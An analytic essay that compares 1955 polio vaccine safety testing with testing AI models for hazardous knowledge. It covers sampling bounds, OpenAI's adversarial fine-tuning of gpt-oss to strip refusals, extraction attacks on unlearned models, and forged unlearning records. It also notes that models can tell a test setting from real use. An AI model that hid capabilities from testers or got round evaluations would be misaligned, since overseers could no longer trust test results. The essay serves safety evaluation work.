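In one case the epidemiological evidence and the laboratory results conflicted. In May 1955 doctors in Pennsylvania reported a few cases of polio after injections of Wyeth's vaccine, and in three of them the paralysis began in the injected limb. Investigators then found more cases among relatives and neighbours, but also among people with no connection to the vaccine, so natural polio could have explained them all. The later Maryland cases were harder to dismiss, because they all followed injections from a single lot. The surveillance unit wrote a separate report on the question that August, *The Wyeth Problem* (1955). But no laboratory had found virus in the lot, as Langmuir and colleagues reported in November.

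The formula shows why this did not settle the matter. Suppose the pattern of cases alone made someone 80 percent sure that the lot contained live virus. If the tests would pass such a lot 8 percent of the time, a clean result should reduce that confidence to about 25 percent. If they would pass it 66 percent of the time, as they might with p at 1/30, it should fall only to about 73 percent. Because nobody knew p, two careful people could reasonably disagree about how much a clean result proved. Finding virus would have left little room for disagreement.

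### From vaccine samples to prompts

A developer can apply the same arithmetic to prompts. Suppose it draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection of questions about a dangerous subject, and the model gives no hazardous answers. If the model would give hazardous answers to a share r of the prompts in the collection, the chance of 3,000 clean answers is (1 − r)^3000, which is close to e^(−3000r). This chance is about 5 percent when r is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent.

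After 3,000 clean answers in a row, the 95 percent upper bound on the true share of answers that are not clean is 0.1 percent. If the true share were higher, a run of 3,000 clean answers would occur less than one time in 20. The same rule applies to vaccine, where a clean test of v cc puts an upper bound of 3 ÷ v on pm.

The upper bound also depends on the test's sensitivity, which is how often it reveals hazardous knowledge that the model has. If the test reveals that knowledge only one time in ten, the upper bound rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. A model might refuse a tester's question but answer when a user words it differently, or a grader might overlook a hazardous answer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that advanced models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release harder.

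A test's sensitivity can also be close to zero. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20 percent. Asking the released model more questions would not have revealed more about what it knew.

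Even a bound of 0.1 percent can leave a substantial risk. If the true share of prompts that produce a hazardous answer is 0.1 percent, someone who tries 3,000 prompts from the same collection has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one such answer, and a simple program can send that many.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the developer sampled. A child's injection in 1955 was in effect a random draw from the lot, since neither the doctor nor the child could pick out a contaminated dose. Someone trying to misuse a model, by contrast, searches for a prompt that works, and can automate the search. Diamant and colleagues tested a model they had treated with the unlearning method simNPO. It seemed to lack the hazardous knowledge when they asked directly, and asking more direct questions would not have shown otherwise, but it answered most of the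 hazardous questions under their best extraction method.

Vials of vaccine differed, so the laboratory tested some to learn about the others. Models have an advantage here, because every copy is identical and testing one thoroughly tests them all. But a hazard left in a model is not diluted as copies spread. Five live particles in a litre of vaccine can directly infect at most five people, whereas one prompt that extracts a hazardous answer works on every copy, and whoever finds it can publish it. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used open-weight model spreads to the many applications built on it, and that corrections reach those applications only if their developers install them.

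Users can also change an open-weight model after the test. Some will be much more skilled at this than others, but Tse and colleagues point out that other users' lack of skill offers limited protection, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the modified model for everyone else. They conclude that tests based only on prompts and answers give a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

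### Positive controls

A laboratory can check its test on a positive control, a sample known to contain the hazard. The Idaho lots served as positive controls because children's paralysis had already shown that the vaccine contained live virus. Eklund and colleagues could therefore tell that a test on a single monkey usually missed the virus.

The simplest positive control for an AI test is the model before removal. In the experiments by Diamant and colleagues, the untreated model got most of the hazardous biology questions right. This confirms that the questions can detect knowledge in a model that answers freely, but they might still miss knowledge that a treatment has hidden.

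To estimate p, the probability that testers uncover a fact hidden in a model, a developer needs models that are known to contain hidden knowledge. It could teach a model harmless invented facts, hide them with refusals or an unlearning method, and give the model to testers along with others that never saw the facts. If the testers uncover 4 of 40 hidden facts, the estimate of p is 0.1, and the developer should multiply its upper bound on the remaining hazardous knowledge by ten. Facts learned in pretraining would make better controls than invented ones added later, because Deeb and Roger found that unlearning affects the two differently. With either kind of fact, the estimate applies only to the hiding methods the developer tried.

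SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a test result can depend on which version of a model the testers receive. In late 2026, SecureBio, an outside non-profit that works on biological risks, tested several versions of the same model, supplied by OpenAI. One had all its safeguards, another lacked the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and a third had no biological safeguards. Every version with full safeguards refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. But with the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, although its training was meant to make it refuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. If SecureBio had tested only the full product, the results would have been clean and the weakness would have gone unnoticed.

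### Comparison models and relearning

A model that never saw the hazardous documents is a negative control. Its score shows what to expect from guessing and general knowledge, and training it on the subject shows how quickly a model can learn the material from scratch.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used such models to measure how much text a model needs to relearn removed knowledge, with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical text out of the training data and added training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted new ones as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For models with a billion weights, this took more than 20 times as much text as for a model trained with filtering alone. Such a ratio is more informative than a low test score because it estimates how much work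 an attacker would have to do. It does not show that an attacker would find the work too expensive, and the comparison requires training extra models, which is affordable at this size but not for the largest models.

The result of a relearning test also depends on how the testers retrain the model. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines treatments meant to make later harmful fine-tuning ineffective. Developers of these treatments simulate an attacker and adjust the model until the simulated attack fails. The paper tested treated models against attackers who used different data or learning rates (the size of each training step) than the simulated one, or an altered copy of the model. In some cases, the treated model relearned the harmful ability at least as fast as an untreated one.

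*A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that after release an attacker controls the training data, objective, method and number of steps, while any test before release covers only some of these choices. The attacker's one constraint is that the model has to remain fluent and useful. A relearning test should therefore also measure general ability, so that testers do not mistake a broken model for a successful attack.

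If the knowledge does not return in a relearning test, the testers can rule out only easy recovery by the methods they tried.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would alter the model first.

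"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" reports experiments on a nearly final version of the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

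They first used reinforcement learning to reduce the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on public and internal datasets, including the WMDP questions. In early experiments the model had been weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They then compared the trained model with o3 and with three open-weight models from other companies.

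| Biology test | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on creating a threat | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 12 experts with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better |

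SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. Without hints, neither model solved any of the simulated network exercises, which required chaining many steps together. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which security training did little to fix.

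OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the level its safety policy calls High. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, with creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

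OpenAI filtered hazardous documents from gpt-oss's pretraining data and also cut several ordinary biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of the cuts, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models did about equally well in biology, so these tests showed no substantial effect from the cuts. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways, and it does not test the filter for hazardous documents. But it is a good reason not to treat the amount of data removed as a measure of the knowledge removed.

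The study is strong evidence about attackers like the one it simulated, because OpenAI used its best training methods and was trying to succeed. It is weaker on other points, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They did not try further pretraining on the documents the filter had removed, which is the most obvious attack on a model that relies on filtering. They also did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter in a real attack.

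They also caution against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

### Later releases

Recommendations to repeat this kind of test are now common. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the things developers should measure before release. It also warns that some biology benchmarks can be solved from simple statistical features, such as the length of a genetic sequence, so a high score may not mean much either. In a framework from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release.

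Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners examined the model first, then it became more widely available over the internet, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights, but it doesn't test the model against fine-tuning attacks unless someone carries one out during that time.

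Worst-case results also go out of date. The gpt-oss study measured what OpenAI's training methods could extract in the summer of 2025, and an attacker can apply better methods to the same weights years later. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever the training data, the tools or the form of release change materially. If a new test shows that a model with published weights has become too dangerous, the only measures recommended in the framework are ones for the wider community to take.

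## Production records and discarded failures

When the Public Health Service examined the vaccine makers' production histories in May 1955, it found that the records they had been submitting left out every lot that had failed. A maker submitted a record only for a lot it wanted the government to release. If its own tests found live virus, it threw the lot away and did not have to report it. In June, the Public Health Service concluded that the records lacked data essential for judging whether a company performed consistently.

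*Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity* (Brandt, 1978) reports that 9 of the 27 lots Cutter produced contained live virus. Cutter discarded those lots, submitted records only for batches that passed its safety test, and never asked the National Institutes of Health or Salk for help. Brandt calls this irresponsible but adds that the company acted within the letter of the law, because no rule required makers to report discarded vaccine or production difficulties. Treanor likewise writes that Cutter followed all the available guidelines.

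Surgeon General Scheele blamed the makers more directly. According to *Production of Vaccine* (1955), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, he told the American Medical Association on 7 June that the makers had reported only their good batches, so the government had no hint of trouble. This is only partly fair, because the government had not asked for the other batches and knew that several experimental lots had failed in March 1954. William Workman, who headed the government's vaccine laboratory, had warned that month that a lot could pass the tests and still contain live virus.

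Officials lacked each company's failure rate in commercial production, but they got it quickly when they asked. On 5 and 6 May 1955, just over a week after the recall, technical staff from all six companies gave a government committee a full account of their manufacturing, including the lots they had never submitted.

### Why failed lots matter

Discarding a contaminated lot keeps it from reaching children, but its failure is also evidence about the other lots from the same process. Cornfield and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose lots all contain exactly one live particle per litre. Whether a test sample includes a particle is a matter of chance, so some lots fail and are discarded while equally contaminated lots pass.

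They therefore looked for a way to estimate the safety of released vaccine from the share of lots that pass. In their formula, m is the average number of live particles per cc and v is the number of cc tested from each lot. Y is the probability that a lot passes, and P is the probability that one cc of vaccine, which is a single injection, contains at least one live particle. If the test detects every particle, the formula for a single clean test gives:

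Y = e^(−mv)

P = 1 − e^(−m)

Nobody knows m, but it appears in both equations and can be eliminated. Taking the v-th root of the first equation gives e^(−m) = Y^(1/v), and substituting this into the second gives:

P = 1 − Y^(1/v)

Everything on the right side of the equation can be observed. If a company tests 4,500 cc of each lot and 80 percent of its lots pass, P is 1 − 0.8^(1/4500), or about 5 in 100,000. If only two-thirds pass, as at Cutter, P is about 9 in 100,000 with a 4,500 cc test and about 81 in 100,000 with a 500 cc test. P cannot be calculated from records that contain only the passing lots, because the pass rate, Y, then always appears to be 100 percent.

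### When contamination varies between lots

The derivation assumes that all lots are equally contaminated, which was not true at Cutter. When contamination varies, the released vaccine is on average safer than the formula predicts, because the most contaminated lots are the most likely to fail the test. In an extreme case, 80 percent of lots are clean and the other 20 percent are so contaminated that they always fail. The pass rate is still 80 percent, but no released injection contains live virus. For any given pass rate, the released vaccine is least safe when all lots are equally contaminated, because the test then discards lots at random.

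The proof compares two averages over all the lots a company makes. The first is the share that pass a test of v cc, which is the average of e^(−mv), or Y. The second is the share that would also pass if the laboratory tested one more cc, which is the average of e^(−m(v+1)). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that one more cc from a released lot is clean:

1 − P = average of e^(−m(v+1)) ÷ average of e^(−mv)

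The quantity in the top average is e^(−mv) raised to the power (v+1)/v, which is slightly more than 1. For any power above 1, the average of the powers is at least as large as the power of the average. With squares, for example, the numbers 1 and 3 have an average square of 5, while the square of their average is 4. The top line is therefore at least Y^((v+1)/v), and dividing by Y leaves at least Y^(1/v). This gives:

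P ≤ 1 − Y^(1/v)

So the earlier formula becomes an upper bound. It is still an average over all the released vaccine, so a company can meet it while releasing one bad lot among many clean ones. It also includes only particles that the test can detect.

### How many passes in a row

A company's true pass rate is also unknown and may change, so Cornfield and colleagues suggested looking only at recent lots. If the true rate is 80 percent, ten lots in a row will pass about 11 percent of the time, which is too often for ten passes to be convincing. Twenty in a row will pass only 1.2 percent of the time, so twenty straight passes are evidence, at about 99 percent confidence, that the true rate is at least 80 percent. Under their rule, a lot could be released only if it belonged to such a run.

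The general formula for n, the number of passes required, is:

n = log α ÷ (v × log(1 − P))

Here α is the accepted chance of being wrong, so α = 0.01 means 99 percent confidence. To keep P below 5 in 100,000 at that confidence, a company needs 92 lots in a row to pass if it tests 1,000 cc of each, 18 if it tests 5,000 cc, and 9 if it tests 10,000 cc. The total volume tested is roughly 90,000 cc in each case, so the rule in effect adds together the clean tests of successive lots. To get the same assurance from one lot of average size, the laboratory would have to use up about a third of it.

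Adding tests together in this way is valid only if the company counts the failures too. If each lot had a two-thirds chance of passing, a company would make 20 lots in a row without a failure about 3 times in 10,000. But it would get 20 passing lots from about 30 on average, and if it reported only those 20, its record would show no failures.

Testing cannot reduce P to zero, and Cornfield and colleagues did not think statistics could determine how low it should be. In 1954, about 50 in 100,000 children aged five to nine in the field trial areas developed paralytic polio, and the vaccine prevented at least half of such cases. If P were 25 in 100,000 and every contaminated injection caused a case, the vaccine could cause about as many cases as it prevented. The researchers also pointed out that Cutter's vaccine was withdrawn after the first six cases in about 400,000 vaccinations, so the acceptable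 level was evidently much lower.

Cornfield and colleagues argued against setting a higher limit based on a child's risk of polio by age 24, which was about 800 in 100,000, many times the risk in a single year. They said nobody yet knew whether the vaccine gave lifelong protection, and they doubted that any community would, or should, accept a vaccine that increased paralysis this year in return for less of it later.

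### The two lots in the 1954 trial

Workman had recommended postponing the field trial until the requirements were stricter. According to Brandt, the National Institutes of Health and the Foundation agreed instead that a company had to produce eleven safe lots in a row before any could be used. A company that failed a third of its lots, as Cutter later did, would produce eleven safe lots in a row only about 1 time in 86. Neither this consistency requirement nor the trial's practice of testing each lot in three laboratories applied to licensed vaccine in 1955. Brandt considers the loss of the triple testing the most obvious cause of the disaster.

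Even in 1954 the requirement seems not to have been applied strictly. Cornfield and colleagues report that the trial used two lots although the lots made just before and just after them had tested positive for live virus. The positive lots were discarded. The statisticians wrote that using the two lots made between them was inconsistent with any consistency rule.

These two lots did no known harm, possibly because the positive results were wrong. Researchers later reread the slides behind those results and, with more experience, decided that all four lots had been negative. Cornfield and colleagues warned that this did not justify the 1954 decision, since nobody knew it at the time.

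The rereading was possible because someone had kept the slides. A failed test may be wrong, and a company should be able to show this by re-examining the evidence. But a company that re-examines only its failures, or repeats a test until it gets a pass and then reports the pass, will make its product look safer than it is. Drug regulators now treat this as a distinct problem. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) advises drug companies on how to evaluate results outside a product's specifications. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) connects an earlier version of this guidance with a 1993 court case against Barr Laboratories. The article says the case showed that companies must not ignore such results and that "testing into compliance", or retesting until something passes, is inappropriate.

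### Testing during production

The reforms of May 1955 added tests at two critical points in production. One used vaccine from the final containers, because virus could get in after the mixed vaccine had passed its test but before workers had filled and sealed the vials. The committee that approved lots under the new rules told the government that a plant's record of consistent performance had influenced it as much as each lot's test results.

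The Public Health Service now argued that testing during production is the main safeguard for any product that has to meet very precise standards, whether a jet engine or a vaccine. A final test was still necessary but was "in no sense a substitute" for these earlier tests. The agency saw little value in having a government laboratory repeat a company's tests. It wanted to learn more about what the tests could detect.

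The agency wanted measurements at more stages of the process, including the bad results. Salk had also looked to the process, which he believed guaranteed safety, but he relied on a calculation for the part that nobody measured. Cornfield and colleagues thought it dangerous to rely on either the process or the final test alone.

An AI developer can also test during production. It can check a data filter by adding known hazardous documents to the incoming text, counting how many the filter catches, and removing the rest before training begins. It can also test saved copies of the model as training proceeds. A sudden rise in hazardous knowledge from one copy to the next would suggest that the filter had missed something in the text used in between, and the developer could search that text instead of the whole training set.

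### Discarded versions of a model

AI developers also produce versions that nobody outside the company sees. They may try several filters or unlearning methods, each with different settings, and release the version that does best. This is normal engineering, but it can make a clean test result much less informative.

Suppose a developer makes 20 treated versions of a model, all of which still have the hazardous knowledge. Its test misses the knowledge in a bad version 8 percent of the time, which is also how often a 500 cc test misses five live particles per litre. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is:

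1 − 0.92^20 = 0.81

The developer therefore has an 81 percent chance of getting a version that passed, even though the method never worked. It can then truthfully report that the released model passed.

How much a passing test should reassure an outsider depends on how many versions the developer made. If the outsider initially thinks the method is equally likely to work always or never, and the developer made one version that passed, the chance that the hazard remains falls to about 7 percent. If the developer made 20 versions and reveals only that at least one passed, the chance falls only to about 45 percent. If the developer also reveals that the other 19 failed, the outsider knows that the method does not reliably work, provided the test gives no false alarms.

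The same calculation applies to repeated tests of a single version. If a developer tests a bad model 20 times with fresh prompts and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass is again 81 percent. If the model must pass three tests in a row and gets only one attempt, the chance is 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 1 in 2,000.

The misses may not be independent. Versions made by the same method and tested on the same questions will often pass or fail together, and if they always did, the chance of at least one pass would stay at 8 percent however many versions there were. But even without lucky passes, a developer that picks the best of many versions may choose the one whose remaining knowledge that particular test is least able to detect. For example, a developer that compared the models in the study by Diamant and colleagues only by asking direct questions would have ranked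 the one treated with simNPO close to the best.

A developer can keep some of its test questions and extraction methods out of development and use them only once, on the version it has chosen. It can also list each version before testing it, so that nobody can quietly drop one afterwards. The list should include every release candidate, what the developer changed from one to the next, every test and its result, and the reason for each rejection. If the developer thinks a failure was a grading mistake, it should keep the model's answers so that others can reread them. The developer can safely disclose most of this, because the number of failed versions and their scores do not help anyone make a weapon.

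Researchers have already shown that such reporting is possible. Che and colleagues disclosed that they tested 65 treated versions and that their main results were for the best version from each method. O'Brien and colleagues noted that commercial developers have disclosed much less about their filtering.

### Consistency for models

The consistency rule is harder to apply to AI models than the requirement to report failures. A vaccine maker produces many lots by nearly the same process, but a developer may release only a few large models a year and change its methods each time. By the time a developer had made twenty successful releases in a row, the earliest would provide little evidence about the latest.

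A developer could instead repeat the process on small models. If 20 in a row pass, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the process produces a passing small model at least 86 percent of the time. The developer then has to assume that the process works as well on a large model. This approach is better suited to unlearning, where the results can vary with the settings and with chance, than to filtering. Twenty models trained on the output of the same filter all learn from the same missed documents, so their agreement is little evidence of how good the filter is.

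The bound on P gives the risk of a single injection drawn from many lots. Every user of a model receives the same weights, so the bound does not apply to models.

### What training records can prove

Even complete records are useful only if outsiders have some reason to believe them. A vaccine inspector could compare a company's paperwork with its stocks and equipment. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that an AI model's weights cannot prove which data produced them, so an inspector may not be able to verify training records by checking them against the weights.

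At each training step, the computer takes a small batch of documents, works out how each one would change the model's weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have nearly the same average. For example, changes of 3 and 1 to a weight average to 2, and so do changes of 2.5 and 1.5. Thudi and colleagues showed that someone can search for batches that leave out a particular document but change the weights in almost the same way. A developer that had trained on a hazardous document could then present a false record in which the document never appears.

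Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot prove that it removed a document from a model by showing that the model's weights are close to those of one retrained without it, since training might produce the same weights with or without the document. The developer can at most give auditors evidence that it carried out a particular procedure.

Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dispute how easy such forgery is. They give conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights, and these conditions held at every point in training that they checked. Small differences also grew during training and led to noticeably different models. Forgery is therefore much harder if the inspector requires an exact match. But even honest large training runs often can't be repeated exactly, because computers may add long lists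 of numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. An inspector usually has to allow some tolerance, which leaves some room for forgery.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a model's whole training history, called a proof of training data. The developer hands over its data, its code and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. An inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. A model is also temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, so the inspector can test a saved copy on the documents the developer claims to have used just before it. If the copy shows no such advantage, the record is suspect.

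The procedure detected many kinds of false record in experiments, but it is weakest against small secret additions to the data. This is a serious limitation because hazardous content may be a tiny share of the training text. A proof of training data also shows only which documents the developer used. Someone still has to search them for hazardous content, and that search can miss the same documents that the filter missed.

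Developers can also cheat on checks of unlearning. In one kind of check, a person marks some of their own data with an unusual pattern, asks the developer to make the model unlearn that data, and then tests whether the model still reacts to the pattern. In another, the developer supplies a record of its unlearning steps and an inspector repeats them. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Binchi Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes dishonest procedures that passed both kinds of check while the model kept what it had learned from the data.

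Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Unlearning Imperative* and found no widely accepted standard for measuring, verifying or guaranteeing unlearning in language models. They distinguish evaluation, which measures how well a method meets its goals, from verification, which is meant to certify the removal with a definite bound. Most of what developers can do today is evaluation.

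Several common measures in the survey would be of limited use to an inspector. One compares the treated model's answers with those of a model trained without the data, and it works only on a benchmark of invented facts that researchers added. Another measures how closely the model's wording matches the removed text, but a model can express the same knowledge in different words. A third, the membership inference attack, is meant to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. Kang and colleagues call it a standard method where retraining is impractical. It is too narrow for hazardous content, because other documents may contain the same facts.

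The survey also describes work at the University of California, Riverside, on certified unlearning that does not need the original training data. This could help a company that no longer has the data. An inspector would still need to know that the company had applied the method to the model it released.

A developer's records can therefore provide fairly good evidence that it ran a certain filter on certain data, and an inspector can repeat parts of the work. The finished model still has to be tested, because records cannot establish that it lacks a capability. For such a test, records are mainly useful for showing how many earlier versions failed it.

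### The version that users receive

A test result applies only to the version tested. The makers of the polio vaccine planned to leave out merthiolate, a preservative suspected of weakening it. In December 1954 the government's vaccine laboratory told them that the new vaccine was technically a different product from the one in the field trial, and that it would need more data before licensing it. The makers supplied data on 6,000 injected children.

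Developers often change a model after removing hazardous knowledge from it. They may train it further to follow instructions, or compress it so it runs on cheaper computers. Che and colleagues noted that compression can undo unlearning, and O'Brien and colleagues found that further training can too.

The final version therefore needs its own test, just as the vaccine in the final containers did. If a developer offers full-size and compressed versions, it should test each one. OpenAI attacked a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model. The results are good evidence about the published weights, assuming the last changes did not affect the model's knowledge of biology. They are weaker evidence about the smaller model.

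Confirming that the released version is the one that was tested is in one respect easier for an AI model than it was for the vaccine. A developer can compute a hash of the tested file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does, and publish it with the test results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the hash of their copy and confirm that they have the tested version. Users of a hosted model cannot do this, because they never receive the file. The check also stops being useful once someone else modifies the weights. But many people compress open-weight models in a few standard ways, and a developer can produce and test those compressed versions before release.

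## Who checks the claim and who answers for it

A hash can show users that they have the version that passed a test, but they still have to decide how much to trust the test. Companies often say that an independent body was involved, which can mean very different things depending on who chooses the sample, who runs the test, who sees the records, and who can stop the release. For example, a laboratory that tests only the vials a company sends it does not choose the sample, and it may have no say in what the company does with the result.

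### From three laboratories to a paper review

In 1954 the National Foundation agreed not to use any lot in the field trial until three laboratories had tested it for safety: the maker's own, Salk's, and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control. The makers supplied the samples, which the agreement required them to take after mixing the three strains and before bottling. The Foundation's Vaccine Advisory Committee then had to approve the lot.

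The government had no legal role in the trial. Brandt explains that an experiment needed no licence, so Workman's laboratory tested the trial vaccine only because the Foundation had invited it to. Officials were glad to accept, and one of them feared that the Public Health Service would otherwise take months to act on licence applications when the public would want action within hours. Workman could not legally postpone the trial, but his laboratory could in practice keep a lot out of it, because the Foundation had agreed not to use any lot that failed there.

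Once the vaccine was licensed, the laboratory could legally hold back any lot, but it did less testing of its own. According to the Public Health Service, it completed tissue culture tests on about half of the lots before releasing them, and both monkey and tissue culture tests on only six. It released most lots based on the maker's record, which was normal for vaccines and similar products. Two or more of its scientists read each record independently. A second reader can catch an error the first one missed, but they all relied on the maker's record, which left out the failed lots.

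Brandt writes that the laboratory had the right to make spot checks but did not use it. The Public Health Service's figures contradict this. They are probably more reliable because they are specific and date from June 1955, although the agency had an obvious interest in looking diligent. Even by the agency's figures, 34 of the 40 lots released by 27 April had not been through the full set of government tests before release.

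### Bernice Eddy's warning

Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the laboratory, had already found a problem with Cutter's vaccine. The Washington Post (2020), in *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955*, reports that she tested six Cutter samples from August to November 1954, and that three of them paralysed monkeys. When she asked a colleague what was wrong with the animals, the colleague said someone had given them polio, and Eddy replied that they had been given the vaccine.

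Eddy reported the results to Workman, who never passed them on to the committee that advised on licensing. The newspaper's source for this is Offit's history of the incident, and its source for the test results is a report in the Congressional Record. Both were written well after the event, so these details are less certain than the figures the government published in 1955.

According to the Public Health Service's own account, the six production lots its laboratory had fully tested by 12 April 1955 were all negative. Its calendar of events omits Eddy's results but lists plant inspections and a meeting about weakened vaccine from the same autumn. The laboratory's results and Eddy's can both be correct. The makers first submitted production lots in January 1955, so Eddy must have tested earlier material. At most two of the six lots were Cutter's, since they included at least one from each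 of five makers.

Eddy's results also fit Cutter's own failure rate of 9 lots in 27. If each of Eddy's six samples had a one-in-three chance of containing live virus, three or more would contain it about 32 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because Eddy and Cutter may not have used equally sensitive tests. Still, it suggests that the licensing committee could have learned from Eddy roughly what Cutter's submitted records left out.

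Three positives in six were a good reason to ask Cutter how many of its other lots had failed before giving it a licence. They did not prove that later lots would be dangerous, and when researchers reread the slides, they decided that the positive results for two of the 1954 lots were wrong. The consultants who recommended licensing met Workman in Ann Arbor on 12 April and decided the same day. Eddy had run the right test, but the results could reach those consultants only through Workman.

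### The reforms of 1955

On 25 May 1955 the Surgeon General announced a committee of scientists to advise on each batch of vaccine before the government cleared it, according to the news report *U.S. Tightens Standard Of Polio Vaccine*. James Shannon of the National Institutes of Health chaired the committee, and its members included Francis, Salk and Bodian. Bodian's monkey experiments had helped link the cases to Cutter's vaccine.

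Salk's membership gave the committee rare expertise, but it also meant the vaccine's inventor was helping to decide which lots were safe. Salk later testified that some tougher tests introduced after the incident were probably unnecessary. The Foundation had been more careful in 1954, when it chose Francis rather than Salk to evaluate the field trial. Francis had insisted on complete control, with no supervision and no deadline, and the Foundation agreed even though it was paying for the work.

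In June the government also moved vaccine control from a research institute, where one laboratory among several had handled it, to a new, separate Division of Biologics Standards. Brandt reports that the old laboratory had a staff of 35 and the new division had four times as many. The minimum requirements, which makers had followed voluntarily, were to become binding regulations. By 8 July the division had assigned six scientists to the six makers' plants to watch production and testing.

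In mid-May, the reviewers ordered Parke Davis to withdraw one lot of vaccine that the laboratory had approved earlier, while clearing the rest of the company's vaccine for a second time.

| | Chose the sample | Ran the tests | Saw the records | Could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 field trial | Maker, at a fixed point in production | Maker, Salk and the government | Government and the Foundation | The Foundation's committee |
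| April 1955 | Maker | Maker, and the government for some lots | Government, for lots that had passed | Government |
| From summer 1955 | Maker, under stricter sampling rules | Mainly the maker, with government scientists in the plants | Government, partly through those scientists | Government, advised by the new committee |

The new system did not bring back the triple testing of 1954. The Public Health Service thought that repeating the makers' tests "adds little to the safety factor", and preferred to have its scientists check that the makers tested well and interpreted the results critically. Whether the agency was right depends on how sensitive the test is. If the test detects every live particle in a 500 cc sample, a second test catches most of the lots with five live particles per litre that the first one missed. But if it detects only one particle in 30, Cornfield and colleagues'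 formula gives such lots a pass rate of 92 percent after one test and 85 percent after two, so repetition hardly helps. Repetition does help against a careless or dishonest maker, which the agency rather neglected in its argument.

Some officials wanted the government to do even less. Brandt quotes confidential memos from May 1955 by Victor Haas, who headed the institute that then included the laboratory. Haas argued that safety was ultimately the manufacturers' responsibility, that constant government testing would destroy their initiative, and that more testing and inspection would not have prevented the Cutter incident. He thought occasional inspections, reviews of paperwork and spot tests should be enough once the field trial had shown that manufacturers could make safe vaccine.

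But the trial had used none of Cutter's vaccine. Brandt also replies that closer inspection would have exposed the makers' production difficulties. That seems right for inspection of the whole process, but retesting the lots the makers chose to submit might have revealed much less.

### Outside evaluators of AI models

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

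OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study how models behave or work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

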